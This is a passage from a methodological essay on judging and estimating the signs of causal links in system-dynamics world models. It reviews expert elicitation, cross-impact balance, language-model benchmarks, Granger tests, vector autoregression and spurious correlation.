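Defenders of causal loop diagrams usually say the diagrams have a more modest purpose. Sterman recommends them for quickly noting hypotheses, drawing out what a team believes, and communicating the feedback loops that seem to cause a problem. Schaffernicht partly agrees. He finds them useful for exploring beliefs about causes and for explaining a simulation that someone has already run, and he suggests that a course could combine them with stock-and-flow models. He also reports a reviewer's reply that practitioners do not use the diagrams for purposes the diagrams cannot serve.

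The defence works if a simulation follows. To write the equations, the modeller has to decide which variables are stocks, and the program then adds births to the population whatever the students thought the arrow meant. The defence is much weaker when the signs go straight into a matrix that a computer multiplies, because the matrix has the same omissions as the diagram and no later step forces anyone to notice them.

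### Asking a group

One modeller seldom knows enough to sign every link in a world model, so modellers often consult a group. In group model building, a facilitator helps people who know different parts of the system draw the diagram together. Participants can challenge each other's proposed mechanisms, and a disagreement about a sign often reveals two causal paths hidden behind a single link. However, a senior or talkative participant can sway the rest.

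The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation, removes that pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends them a summary of the answers, and they use it to revise their own. They repeat this for several rounds, until the answers stop changing much.

Roberts, who worked at RAND, proposed Delphi for estimating the strength of links as well as their direction. He would start with every possible link and give a weight of zero to those that turned out not to matter. He also wanted a second number for each link to describe its timing, so each expert would have to supply 84 numbers per round for his energy diagram of seven variables. He expected this to be the crucial problem of the method, difficult enough to deserve a study of its own.

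Summaries can also hide the most useful answer. Suppose five experts give a link the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and −0.5. The average is 0.14 and the median is 0.3, both of which suggest a plus. But the fifth expert may have thought of a path that the others overlooked. If the coordinator circulates only the numbers, that expert will probably move towards the group's view, and the path will be left out of the diagram. Circulating the reasons with the numbers is safer. Even then, agreement shows only that the experts share a belief, which they may all have learned from the same textbooks.

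### A judged matrix of the whole world

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre that studies global crises, built its Polycrisis Core Model, an influence matrix of the world, entirely from judgement. A "polycrisis" is a set of global crises that feed one another. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2.5.

The model has eleven variables, called descriptors: the economy, type of government, world order, inequality, conflict, energy, climate, health, food, transport and information technology. Each descriptor takes one of several qualitative states. Health, for example, can be a high, medium or low burden of disease. Five descriptors have five states, two have four and four have three, which makes 45 states in all. A scenario consists of one state for each descriptor, so there are 5⁵ × 4² × 3⁴ = 4,050,000 possible scenarios.

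The team judged how every state of one descriptor would affect every state of each other descriptor in 2040, on a scale from −3 to +3. A plus means the first state promotes the second, a minus means the first inhibits the second, and a number further from zero means the team was more confident. For example, they scored the influence of widespread state collapse on the fragmentation of the world order as 3. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* lists literature reviews, expert consultations and "experienced estimation" as possible sources for these judgements.

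Working with states solves Roberts's problem of the link that changes sign, because a team can judge that a moderate level of one variable promotes something and a high level inhibits it. But it requires a much larger matrix. Eleven variables have 110 possible links, so they would need 110 signs, whereas the Polycrisis Core Model needs 1,832 judgements.

The numbers measure confidence rather than the size of the effect, so they are not link weights. A slight but certain influence would score 3, while a possibly enormous but doubtful one might score 1. The method then adds the scores as if they measured the same thing. A zero can mean that there is no influence, that opposite influences cancel, or that the team did not know.

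### How cross-impact balance scores a scenario

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balance, the method for finding stable scenarios. Homer-Dixon (2026) explains it in *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* using a small example with three descriptors. Descriptors 1 and 2 have two states each, and descriptor 3 has three.

| Cause ↓ / Effect → | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | 3A | 3B | 3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
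| **1A** | | | 3 | −3 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| **1B** | | | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **2A** | 1 | −1 | | | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| **2B** | 0 | 0 | | | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **3A** | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| **3B** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| **3C** | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | | | |

The scores for one state's influence on all the states of another descriptor must add up to zero, as 3 and −3 do in the top row. A team that is confident a cause promotes one outcome must therefore be equally confident that the cause inhibits the alternatives.

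To test the scenario 1B, 2A, 3C, one adds up the three rows for those states. Descriptor 1 is inconsistent, because the scenario's 1B has a total of −3 and 1A has 3. Descriptor 2 is consistent, because 2A has 1 and 2B has −1. Descriptor 3 is inconsistent, because the scenario's 3C has 0 and 3A has 2. A scenario counts as stable if every descriptor is consistent.

The method assumes that an unstable scenario will shift until it becomes stable. Under the "local" rule, only the descriptor with the largest mismatch changes. Here that is descriptor 1, with a mismatch of 6 compared with 2 for descriptor 3, so 1B becomes 1A. The new totals are highest for 1A, 2A and 3C, and the scenario is now stable.

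Under the "global" rule, all inconsistent descriptors change at once. The same scenario then becomes 1A, 2A, 3A. The totals for that scenario favour 1B, 2A and 3C, the starting scenario, so the two alternate for ever. With the same matrix, whether this scenario settles depends on the rule for moving between scenarios.

### The results of versions 2.5 and 3.0

Version 2.5 used the global rule. Of its 4.05 million scenarios, eleven were stable, and the team sorted these into three kinds of future. Nine combine poverty, inequality and authoritarian politics, which the team calls Illiberal Decline, and about three million other scenarios lead to them. Another 539,844 lead to a collapse called Mad Max. Only 11,118, or 0.3 per cent of the total, lead to the "Hope attractor", which has strong democracy, little violence and clean technology. The remaining 460,000 or so reach none of the stable scenarios,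 presumably because they cycle like the one above.

The method does not support Homer-Dixon and colleagues' claim that the stable scenarios are the world's most probable futures. The number of scenarios that lead to a future would measure its probability only if the world were equally likely to start in any of the 4.05 million scenarios, but it starts in only one. The steps between scenarios also have no duration, so the model does not predict when a scenario would occur.

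Two of the nine Illiberal Decline scenarios are identical except that warming by 2100 is between 2.5 and 4 degrees in one and above 4 degrees in the other. Both can be stable only if the influences on the climate favour the two states exactly equally. The same is true of another pair. Moving a few points between those two climate states could therefore remove two of the eleven stable scenarios.

Version 3.0, which Homer-Dixon presented in April 2026, uses an "allowed-local" rule, under which only the most inconsistent descriptor changes, and only by a move the team considers possible. Global warming, for example, cannot jump from below 2.5 degrees to above 4 without passing through the middle range. Version 3.0 again has eleven stable scenarios. The Hope attractor now draws in 51,733 scenarios, nearly five times as many as before. Mad Max draws in 688,451, and Illiberal Blocs, the largest,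 about 1.67 million.

The team must have changed some of its judgements or definitions as well as the rule. Mad Max has a different energy state in the two versions, and whether a scenario is stable depends only on the matrix.

Homer-Dixon also reports a starting point for the Hope attractor that is only two social and two material steps from the present state of the world. He calls the attractor "neither speculative nor aspirational" because it emerges from nearly two thousand judgements, but it therefore depends on how sound those judgements are. By the team's scoring of wellbeing, the Hope attractor has the best available state in nine of the eleven descriptors, and Mad Max has the worst in seven. The world may work like that, since wars ruin economies and failing economies ruin health services, but a team that merely expected good things to go together would produce the same pattern.

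Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their values inevitably affect their judgement, especially of emotionally charged scenarios, and they plan to publish the reasons for each score so that others can enter their own scores. They also hope that the errors are unbiased and will largely cancel out. Random errors would tend to cancel, but a belief that the whole team shares pushes many of the 1,832 scores in the same direction. Having independent teams score the same matrix without seeing each other's answers would test for this bias better than collecting more scores from one team.

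### Diagrams drawn by language models

Language models can now draw and sign a causal loop diagram from a written description in seconds. An early program, SDBot, asked GPT-4 Turbo for the links and then separately for their signs. Its successor, sd-ai, asks for both at once. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested sd-ai with eleven language models.

The tests described imaginary systems with invented nouns as variables, so that the models could not rely on what they had learned about the world. The sentences took the form "the more X there are, the fewer Y there are". Of the 24 tests, four had a single link, fourteen had one loop, and six had several overlapping loops. To pass, a model had to reproduce every link with its direction and sign, and add no extra links.

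GPT-4.5 and o1, both from OpenAI, passed all 24 tests. GPT-4o found every link but passed only ten tests. In all fourteen failures, it marked sentences of the form "the less X, the fewer Y" with a minus instead of a plus. Richardson found a similar mistake in beginners, who also let words describing a decrease decide the sign. Across the eleven models, wrong signs were the most common error, even though the text stated every sign. They were the only error in 60 of the 123 failures and occurred alongside other errors in some of the others.

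Reading a link's sign from a sentence is much easier than judging it. Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), from the same group, later tested the two skills separately in *BEAMS*. They gave seven models from Google and Anthropic 53 tests of drawing causal loop diagrams. On the 24 tests with invented words, the models scored between 83 and 100 per cent. Three other tests described real situations, such as epidemics or organisational change, and a model failed if it missed a link that experts considered essential or gave one the wrong sign. Four models passed one of these three tests, and the other three models passed none.

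Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, ran the same 53 tests on a wider range of models, including some that run on a single powerful desktop computer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 89 per cent, and the best desktop model, Kimi K2.5, reached 77 per cent. No model passed all three tests of real situations, and most passed one or none. When asked to extend an existing diagram, the desktop models tended to drop old links and invent new ones that closed a loop. An invented loop is a serious error because the loops determine the system's behaviour.

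Three tests are far too few to rank the models, and the scores do not separate wrong signs from missing links. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better. Still, the gap between transcribing and judging appeared in nearly every model. Metcalf and Schoenberg sensibly advise users to supply the variables, the suspected loops and the limits of the system themselves, but this leaves most of the judgement about signs with the user.

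In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) built a larger test from real academic papers, which vary in length and differ greatly in how explicitly they state causal relations. They argue that earlier tests relied on short, simplified passages and so did not reflect real reasoning.

The comparison with people most favourable to language models comes from Reinholtz (2025), in *Human-Guided, AI-Accelerated System Dynamics via Pipeline Algebra*, a doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University. Over three semesters, 43 graduate students had to find at least two causal loops in a chapter by the psychologist Irving Janis on groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubts. Reinholtz gave OpenAI's o1 the same question, asking it to answer as an outstanding student or scholar in some runs and as an average student in another.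 The runs in the outstanding roles took the top three places, and the average-student run ranked in the lower middle.

Reinholtz ranked the diagrams by their number of loops, counted both with and without certain redundant shortcuts, and not by whether the links or signs were right. The top three had between 8 and 13 loops. The instructor's reference diagram had three and came ninth. If that diagram is a good answer, the ranking doesn't measure quality, since an invented link can add loops but never remove them. The students also had little reason to look for more than the two loops that the question required. Reinholtz admits that the measure is probably not the best one and says that people must check everything the model produces. The experiment shows that o1 could draw much more elaborate diagrams than most students, but not how many of its signs were correct.

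*Evaluation and Review of Causal Loop Diagrams using Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 System Dynamics Conference, proposes a more modest use of language models. Its method has a model draw the same system many times and compares the whole set with a diagram by human experts, as a quick review before people examine the diagram. A link that appears in most of the drawings but not in the experts' diagram deserves another check. But the drawings all come from one model with one body of training text, so they are not independent opinions, as experts' answers in a Delphi study are meant to be. Schoenberg and colleagues warn that published articles, too, sometimes present correlations as causes. A wrong sign that is common in print could therefore appear in every drawing.

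## Estimating links and signs from historical data

A modeller can also estimate signs from historical data, which do not depend on what experts believe or on what a language model has read. The usual procedure is to put all the series on one time scale, remove their trends, test every ordered pair of variables for whether past values of the first help predict the second, assign a sign to each link that passes, enter the signs in a matrix, and list the loops.

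### Preparing the series

The series have to cover the same dates at the same intervals, but often they don't. Population figures are usually yearly, output figures quarterly and price figures monthly. A modeller can interpolate ten yearly population figures into 120 monthly ones, but these still contain only ten observations, and a test that treats them as 120 will understate the uncertainty.

To check for trends, modellers commonly use the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, which fits this equation:

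change in Y[t] = c + d·t + g·Y[t−1] + effects of recent changes in Y + error

If g is zero, Y does not tend to return to its trend line and behaves like a random walk. If g is −0.2, Y closes a fifth of the gap in each period. The test treats g as zero unless there is clear evidence that it is negative. With fifty years of data, a series that closes only 1 per cent of its gap each year will therefore usually count as a random walk.

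Unrelated random walks often look related, including in principal component analysis, but their changes do not. The standard remedy is differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous period.

However, differencing makes measurement errors worse, as an econometrician quoted in Donella Meadows's essay *The Unavoidable A Priori* warns. Around 1970 the world's population was 3.6 billion and grew by about 76 million a year. If each year's count is typically off by 1 per cent, or 36 million, and the errors are independent, the difference between two counts is typically off by about 51 million, which is two-thirds of the change the modeller wants to measure.

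Some pairs of series, such as household consumption and national output, wander but stay close to each other. Econometricians call these pairs cointegrated. Differencing loses the information that the gap between them tends to close, so econometricians use an error-correction model, which predicts each change from earlier changes and from the size of the gap.

### The Granger test

The economist Clive Granger proposed the most widely used test of a single link in 1969. To test whether X helps to predict Y, the modeller fits two regressions. The first uses only Y's own past, and the second adds the past of X:

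Y[t] = a0 + a1·Y[t−1] + … + ap·Y[t−p] + error  
Y[t] = a0 + a1·Y[t−1] + … + ap·Y[t−p] + b1·X[t−1] + … + bp·X[t−p] + error

Here p is the number of past periods, or lags. Modellers choose it with a formula that rewards a close fit and penalises extra lags. Each regression leaves some error, and SSR is the sum of the squared errors. With T observations, the test statistic is

F = [(SSR of the first − SSR of the second) / p] / [SSR of the second / (T − 2p − 1)]

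Suppose we have 100 months of data and use two lags, and adding X reduces the sum of squared errors from 50 to 45. Then F = (5/2) / (45/95) = 5.3. If X had no predictive value, F would exceed 3.1 only 5 per cent of the time, so X is significant at the 5 per cent level.

Passing a Granger test means that X's past helps to predict Y's future, which is weaker than X causing Y. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm but doesn't cause it. The test's F statistic also doesn't indicate whether the link is positive or negative. Replacing X with −X reverses the sign of every coefficient b on X's past values but leaves F unchanged, so the sign of the link has to come from somewhere else.

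### Transfer entropy

The Granger regressions are linear and can miss a nonlinear link. Suppose X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 at random, and Y in the next period equals X squared. The best-fitting straight line is flat, so in a long enough series the estimated effect is close to zero, although X determines Y completely.

Transfer entropy detects such links by comparing two sets of probabilities for Y, one based on Y's past alone and the other on the pasts of both variables:

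TE(X→Y) = Σ p(y, past y, past x) · log [ p(y | past y, past x) / p(y | past y) ]

The sum runs over every combination of values. In the example, Y is 1 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, and its own past does not help predict its next value, so the uncertainty is 0.92 bits (a bit is a unit of information). Knowing X removes all of this uncertainty, so the transfer entropy is also 0.92 bits. To check whether a transfer entropy value could have arisen by chance, the modeller shuffles the data many times and recalculates it each time.

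Estimating transfer entropy takes a lot of data. If X and Y can each be low, medium or high, there are 27 combinations of Y, past Y and past X, and fifty yearly values provide fewer than two observations for each on average. Transfer entropy is also never negative, so it doesn't show whether a link is positive or negative.

### Seventy-two candidate links

Prada Rico, Ortiz Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Building Validated Causal Loops*, carried out the whole procedure as groundwork for a model of new-car sales in Bogotá. Their nine variables were output, population, industrial production, unemployment, exports, household consumption, inflation, the interest rate and foreign investment. They drew a fishbone diagram for each variable, with the other eight as possible causes. This gave 72 candidate links, every possible link between the nine variables, so the diagrams did not rule anything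 out.

The data were monthly series from 2005 to 2016. Most of the variables were non-stationary until the team differenced them, and most relations looked roughly linear, so the team relied mainly on Granger tests and on error-correction models for cointegrated series. Only 28 of the 72 links were significant at the 5 per cent level. Industrial production helped predict output (F = 18.67), and so did population (F = 12.43). Output did not help predict population (F = 0.93), and neither unemployment nor inflation helped predict output.

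The team gave each surviving link the sign of the Pearson correlation between its two series. For example, the interest rate and inflation had a correlation of −0.567, so the link from the interest rate to inflation got a minus. The team then identified five feedback loops and built a simulation of car sales. They report that it explained 89 per cent of the variation in monthly registrations (R² = 0.89), with a mean error of 6.7 per cent.

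### Checking the 28 links

If none of the 72 links were real, about 3.6 would still pass at the 5 per cent level. Twenty-eight passed, so chance alone can explain only about one in eight of them.

The larger problem is that each test compared only two variables. Suppose a rise in the world oil price increases Colombia's exports at once and its household consumption three months later. Exports will then help to predict consumption even if they have no effect on it. Similarly, if A affects B and B affects C, then A will often help to predict C, and the matrix gains a direct link that doesn't exist. Longer series make these errors more common, whereas the share of non-existent links that pass by chance stays at about 5 per cent.

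A failed test is not good evidence against a link either. Twelve years of monthly data contain almost no information about an effect that works through schooling, marriage and family size over a generation. Prada Rico and colleagues acknowledge that their finding about output and population applies only to time scales relevant to policy. A world model covers a century or more, which is long enough for slow links to matter, but a modeller who deleted every link that failed on a short record would mostly delete those slow links.

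It is also unclear which variables the team tested. The case study lists nine, but according to the description of the data, screening left 18 for the causality analysis. Eighteen variables would allow 306 links, of which about 15 would pass by chance.

### Checking the five loops

Loops are best listed by computer, because even a small diagram can contain many. Nine variables joined by 28 randomly placed links form about 110 loops on average, and with all 72 possible links they form 125,664. Li and colleagues describe a search that combines successive links to find chains of any length that lead from a variable back to itself with a positive or negative product. Prada Rico and colleagues call their five loops "principal" but give no rule for choosing them. They omit at least one loop that their own tests support, between exports and industrial production, each of which helped to predict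 the other.

| Loop | Reported type | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Output → consumption → output | Reinforcing | Consumption is part of output by definition |
| Exports → industrial production → output → competitiveness → exports | Reinforcing | Competitiveness is not one of the nine variables |
| Population → output → quality of life → population | Reinforcing | Quality of life is not one of the nine variables, and output failed the test as a predictor of population |
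| Inflation → interest rate → inflation | Balancing | The correlation gives both links the same sign |
| Output → unemployment → consumption → output | Balancing | Two minus signs make it reinforcing |

The team states the rule for counting minus signs correctly but misapplies it to the last loop, which it calls balancing because the loop has two. An even number of minus signs makes a loop reinforcing. Here, higher output reduces unemployment, lower unemployment raises consumption, and higher consumption raises output further.

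The error in the inflation loop comes from the method itself. Correlation is the same in both directions, so if two variables affect each other, both links get the same sign and the loop comes out as reinforcing regardless of the data. In the reported loop, inflation raises the interest rate and the interest rate lowers inflation. That is how central banks are supposed to work, but a single correlation of −0.567 would make both links negative. The plus must have come from economic theory.

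This method would immediately cause problems in a world model. It would make the balancing loop between population and deaths reinforcing, because the loop has only two variables.

### The car-sales forecast

The team built the model on data up to 2016 and measured the reported fit on the twelve months of 2017, which they had held back. The model's total registrations for the year were within 0.1 per cent of the actual figure. The team says earlier that it will compare the model with registrations from 2018 to 2023, but it reports results only for 2017.

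This is a reasonable test of a car-sales model, but it does not test the loops, because the economic conditions in each simulated month are scenario inputs that the model converts into purchases. The model never has to predict output, inflation or unemployment from the loops in the table. If the inputs were the actual figures for 2017, the model also had information that a forecaster would not have had. Car sales tend to follow a yearly pattern, so repeating the figure for the same month of 2016 might have scored well, but Prada Rico and colleagues do not compare their model with such a rule.

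The team says the simulation contains only links that passed the tests. However, registrations depend on five quantities, three of which (output per person, the exchange rate and transfers of used cars) are not among the nine variables. Two of the five F values, 12.43 for output per person and 11.56 for the interest rate, are identical to values given earlier for different links, which looks like a copying error.

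### Taking the sign from lagged coefficients

The coefficients b1 to bp in the second Granger regression are a better source of signs than the correlation. They describe how Y responds to earlier changes in X when Y's own past is held fixed, and they can differ between the two directions. A regression of inflation on past interest rates can give a minus while a regression of interest rates on past inflation gives a plus, so this method can find a balancing loop between two variables.

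With several lags, modellers usually summarise the effect of X on Y by summing the coefficients on lagged X. If a1 = 0.5, b1 = 0.4 and b2 = −0.1, that sum is +0.3. A permanent one-unit rise in X eventually raises Y by 0.3 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, because Y also responds to its own past. If b2 were −0.6 instead, Y would rise at first but end up lower than it started. The modeller would then have to decide whether the sign in the matrix stands for the first effect or the eventual one.

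Variables left out of the regression can still make its coefficients misleading. In the oil-price example, the coefficient on exports would be positive even though exports have no effect on consumption.

### Vector autoregression

A vector autoregression deals with this problem, at least for the measured variables, by predicting each variable from the past values of all of them. The modeller then raises one variable by one unit and uses the fitted equations to calculate how the variables change afterwards.

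In an invented two-variable case, suppose the equations, measured from normal levels, are

next inflation = 0.8 × inflation − 0.3 × interest rate  
next interest rate = 0.5 × inflation + 0.6 × interest rate

After a one-point rise in the interest rate, they give:

| Period | Interest rate | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.21 | −0.42 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −0.40 |
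| 4 | −0.25 | −0.29 |

The response in period 1 has the sign of the direct link, so the interest rate's effect on inflation gets a minus. Later responses are total effects, which include feedback from the loop. By period 3 the interest rate is below normal, because lower inflation has led the central bank to cut it. A modeller who took the sign from a late period would put a total effect in a matrix meant for direct effects.

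The calculation assumes that one variable can move while the others stay still for a period. Real shocks often hit several variables at once, so the modeller has to assume which moved first. More effects happen within longer intervals between observations, so the assumption matters more in the yearly data that world models use.

Adding lags also quickly increases the number of coefficients. With one lag, each equation for Pasdirtz's fourteen indicators has 15 coefficients to estimate from 49 usable years of data. With four lags, it has 57 coefficients and 46 usable years, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly.

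### Causal-discovery algorithms

Causal-discovery algorithms are meant to infer the whole diagram from data. One family begins with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link if its two variables are unrelated when others are held fixed. Ice-cream sales and murders are unrelated on equally hot days, so the algorithm removes the link between them if the data include temperature. PCMCI, a version for time series, first finds which past values help predict each variable, then tests every candidate link with those values held fixed. If the test measures a linear relation, the sign of that relation can serve as the sign of the link.

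Many of these algorithms assume that the diagram contains no loops. Itani, Ohannessian and colleagues (2010), in *Structure Learning in Causal Cyclic Networks*, point out that a diagram without loops cannot have the correct causal structure if the real system has feedback, and may give false predictions about interventions. Time-series versions avoid part of this problem because their arrows never point backwards in time. For example, population this year can affect output next year, which can affect population the year after. Effects that happen within a single year are still a problem.

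Fast Causal Inference, a classic causal-discovery algorithm, gives correct output on systems with feedback loops even though its inventors designed it for systems without them. *Loops that Matter*, Schoenberg's doctoral thesis (2020), therefore goes too far in concluding that existing causal-discovery methods cannot work in systems rich in feedback. The algorithm can, however, leave the direction of many links undecided.

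Newer methods handle loops directly. *Causal Discovery from Heteroscedastic Stochastic Dynamical Systems under Imperfect Physical Models* (2026) tests one on simulated feedback systems that never settle down. The method found between 90 and 98 per cent of the true links. That figure does not count false links, so a method that drew every possible link would score 100 per cent.

Tests of this kind depend on simulated data because the true diagram of a real economy is unknown. Herdeanu, Buch and colleagues (2025) found in *CausalDynamics* that most earlier benchmarks used small systems with little randomness and only mild nonlinearity. They built a harder one from thousands of coupled equations and two simplified climate models, and included noise, delays and hidden common causes, all of which occur in world data.

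### The Feedback System Neural Network

*Feedback System Neural Networks for Inferring Causality in Directed Cyclic Graphs* (Schoenberg, 2019) fits a complete simulation to the data and then derives the links from that simulation. Each variable is a stock, and a small neural network calculates its rate of change from the current values of all the stocks, including its own. An optimiser adjusts the networks until the simulated histories match the recorded ones. Before fitting, the modeller can remove any link known not to exist.

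To get the signs, Schoenberg calculates a link score at each moment. For a variable z that depends on x and y, the score for the link from x is

| (change in z due to x alone) / (total change in z) | × sign of [ (change in z due to x alone) / (change in x) ]

Suppose z = 3x − 2y, and that x rises from 1 to 2 while y rises from 1 to 3. Then z falls from 1 to 0. The rise in x alone would have raised z by 3, so x scores +3. The rise in y alone would have lowered z by 4, so y scores −4. Comparing only the movements of x and z would have given the link from x a minus sign, because x rose and z fell.

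Schoenberg tested the method on a simulated system with three stocks and four balancing loops. The training data were two runs from different starting points, each with 100 noise-free readings of every stock. The fitted model had exactly the right links, all with the correct signs. From 100 new random starting points, its predictions were nearly always close to the true values, but its link strengths did not exactly match those of the original system.

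These conditions were very favourable. The three networks have 357 adjustable parameters in total, and the data contained 600 readings. Networks of the same design for Pasdirtz's fourteen indicators would have about 2,900 adjustable parameters and only 700 readings. Those readings would also contain measurement errors and come from a single history with one starting point.

Schoenberg acknowledges that models with quite different causal structures can reproduce the same data almost equally well, and he argues that only experiments on the real system can settle which is right. *Building More Robust System Dynamics Models Through Validation* (Schoenberg and Swartz, 2021) therefore recommends using the method to explore data at the start of a project, with experts checking the links it suggests.

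### Whether to estimate at all

For decades many system dynamicists did not want to estimate anything from time series. Econometricians, who use statistics to measure economic relationships, thought that this made world models worthless. In "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" (1973), the economist William Nordhaus objected that none of the relationships in World2, the model in Forrester's book, rested on observed data or empirical studies.

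Meadows, who had worked on World3, gave system dynamicists' reasons for relying less on statistical estimation. Published statistics are a small part of what people know about a society, and they contain nothing about goals, fears or expectations. Estimation also pushes modellers towards simple equations with a few measurable variables. Over several decades, quantities move outside their historical range. Models built from feedback loops usually keep the same general pattern of behaviour when a coefficient changes, so precise values matter less. She reckoned that econometricians spent about 5 per cent of their time on a model's structure and 95 per cent on its coefficients, and that system dynamicists did the reverse.

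She also reproduced an exchange from a 1962 book that shows why the two sides made so little progress. A critic named Howard asked Forrester to compare a model's output with actual sales figures. Forrester replied that two identical models with different random disturbances would soon diverge, so one could compare only general characteristics such as stability. Howard answered that without a measure of similarity, a claim that the two behave alike "has no content". Another participant, Holt, found it odd that Forrester would put a number on something as vague as integrity but would not accept numerical tests of his models. Howard's objection is hard to answer, because a modeller who alone decides what counts as similar can never fail the test.

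System dynamicists at MIT then tried to show that statistics could mislead. Peter Senge, Nathaniel Mass and John Morecroft generated artificial data from a model of a growing firm whose coefficients they knew, and tried to recover the coefficients by regression. Ordinary regression worked well without measurement error, but often failed with errors of around 5 or 10 per cent. In the model, a larger backlog of orders increases deliveries, which reduces the backlog. The coefficient for this effect was −0.62, but one of Morecroft's regressions gave +0.04.

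Sommer (1984), in *On the Applicability of Econometric Methods to System Dynamics Models*, repeated the experiments and blamed the MIT group's use of regression. The group had estimated the net change in the backlog in one equation, although new orders and deliveries follow different rules. When Sommer estimated the two flows separately, with 10 per cent measurement error, all the signs were right and most of the coefficients were close to the true values. His coefficient for the backlog was −0.60. He also noted that Morecroft's wrong coefficient was statistically insignificant, so a careful econometrician would not have relied on it.

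Delays were harder to estimate, and one true delay of 4 months came out as 9.3 months. Sommer argued that the MIT group's purely random errors were unrealistic, since statistical offices use the same methods for years and tend to repeat the same mistakes. When he made half of the error constant, the estimate improved to 5.2 months. This assumption favours his argument because a constant error cancels out when the modeller looks at changes, but the errors in historical world data are unlikely to be constant.

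The two sides also disagreed about what a statistically insignificant result means. Mass and Senge found that one coefficient was insignificant, set it to zero, and saw the model's behaviour change markedly. They concluded that significance tests can lead modellers to dismiss a link that matters. Sommer replied that they should have estimated the equation again without the variable. When he did so, the share of variation explained fell from 85 to 6 per cent, a clear sign that the variable should not be dropped.

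Sommer makes a good case that regression can recover signs when the modeller already has the right variables and nearly the right equations. Both sides of the debate gave their regressions that advantage, but a world modeller doesn't have it. The opposing argument, that feedback models are insensitive to their coefficients, applies to the sizes of effects but not their signs, since reversing a sign turns a reinforcing loop into a balancing one.

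The system dynamicists' best argument is that world models simulate levels of pollution and resource depletion that nobody has ever recorded. If a link changes sign or only begins to matter at those levels, regression on historical data cannot reveal it, so the modeller has to rely on physical reasoning or on evidence from smaller systems, such as a polluted lake or an exhausted mine.

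## Why correlation can give the wrong causal sign

Prada Rico and colleagues gave each link in their diagram the sign of the correlation between its two variables. People do the same thing by eye when they judge whether two curves on a chart move together. The sign can be wrong even when the data are accurate and one variable does affect the other.

### Unrelated trends

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the English death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was +0.95. By the usual test, the odds against getting a correlation that large by chance were many millions to one, but Yule called the correlation "simply sheer nonsense".

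The usual test assumes that each year's figure is independent of the one before. To see what happens when it isn't, Yule drew playing cards, counting black cards as positive numbers and red cards as negative ones. He made some series from the draws themselves and others from their running totals, which are random walks. In a third kind, the changes persisted from one step to the next, as they do in population growth. For each kind, he then calculated 600 correlations between unrelated series, using ten observations at a time.

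| Kind of series | Correlations beyond ±0.8 |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.7% |
| Random walks | 12% |
| Series with persistent changes | 58% |

In the last group, 220 of the 600 correlations were above 0.9 or below −0.9. Of these, 108 were positive and 112 negative, so a modeller who took a link's sign from one of them would have been about equally likely to get a plus or a minus.

Longer records do not solve the problem. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, simulated pairs of unrelated random walks with 10,000 steps each. The middle 95 per cent of the correlations ran from −0.83 to +0.83. They also proved that, as the walks get longer, the standard deviation of the correlation approaches a value just under 0.5, not zero.

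Regression has the same weakness. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, regressed one random walk of 50 steps on another, unrelated one. In 100 simulations, the standard test at the 5 per cent level wrongly found a relationship 76 times. With five unrelated random walks as explanatory variables, it did so 96 times, and the regressions explained 59 per cent of the variation on average. Using changes in the series instead of levels reduced the false findings to 8 and 6 per cent respectively.

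If each error in a regression is close to the one before, this can be a sign that the equation has left something out or that the variables are unrelated. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which measures this, is about 2 when successive errors are unrelated and approaches 0 when they are nearly the same. In Granger and Newbold's regressions of one random walk on another, it averaged 0.32. They also cite a British regression of consumption on the money stock and one type of spending for 1947 to 1962. The regression explained 99 per cent of the variation in levels, with a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.59, but none of the variation in yearly changes.

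McCallum, in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, argues that a careful researcher would notice such errors and re-estimate the equation to correct for them. In his simulations, the corrected tests produced about the expected number of false findings. This is a good defence of careful regression, but it does not help someone who reads signs off a table of correlations, because the table has no regression errors to inspect.

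### Trends that hide a real link

Differencing also matters when the variables are related. Suppose x and y both trend upward by 1 unit a year, but x is 1 unit above its trend in odd years and 1 unit below it in even years. Each unit of x above its trend lowers y by 0.5, so y is 0.5 below its trend in odd years and 0.5 above it in even years. Over twenty years, the levels of x and y have a correlation of +0.97, but their yearly changes have a correlation of −1, which is the correct sign.

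Johansen (2007) shows in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series* that when two series have straight-line trends, then as the record gets longer their correlation approaches +1 if the trends go in the same direction and −1 if they go in opposite directions. This happens however the movements around the trends are related. Most of the quantities in a world model have risen for a century, so a signed matrix based on their correlations would contain mostly plus signs.

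Johansen advises modelling how the series change over time before interpreting any correlation. In his example, quarterly interest rates in Australia and the United States from 1972 to 1991 have a correlation of 0.60. A cointegration model shows that the Australian rate tended to stay about 3 percentage points above the American one and closed about 17 per cent of any departure from that gap each quarter. The American rate did not respond detectably to these departures.

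### A second path that outweighs the direct one

Differencing does not help when the cause acts on the effect in two ways at once. Suppose x is output, z is pollution and y is population, all measured from their normal levels, and

y = 0.5x − 1.0z  
z = 0.8x

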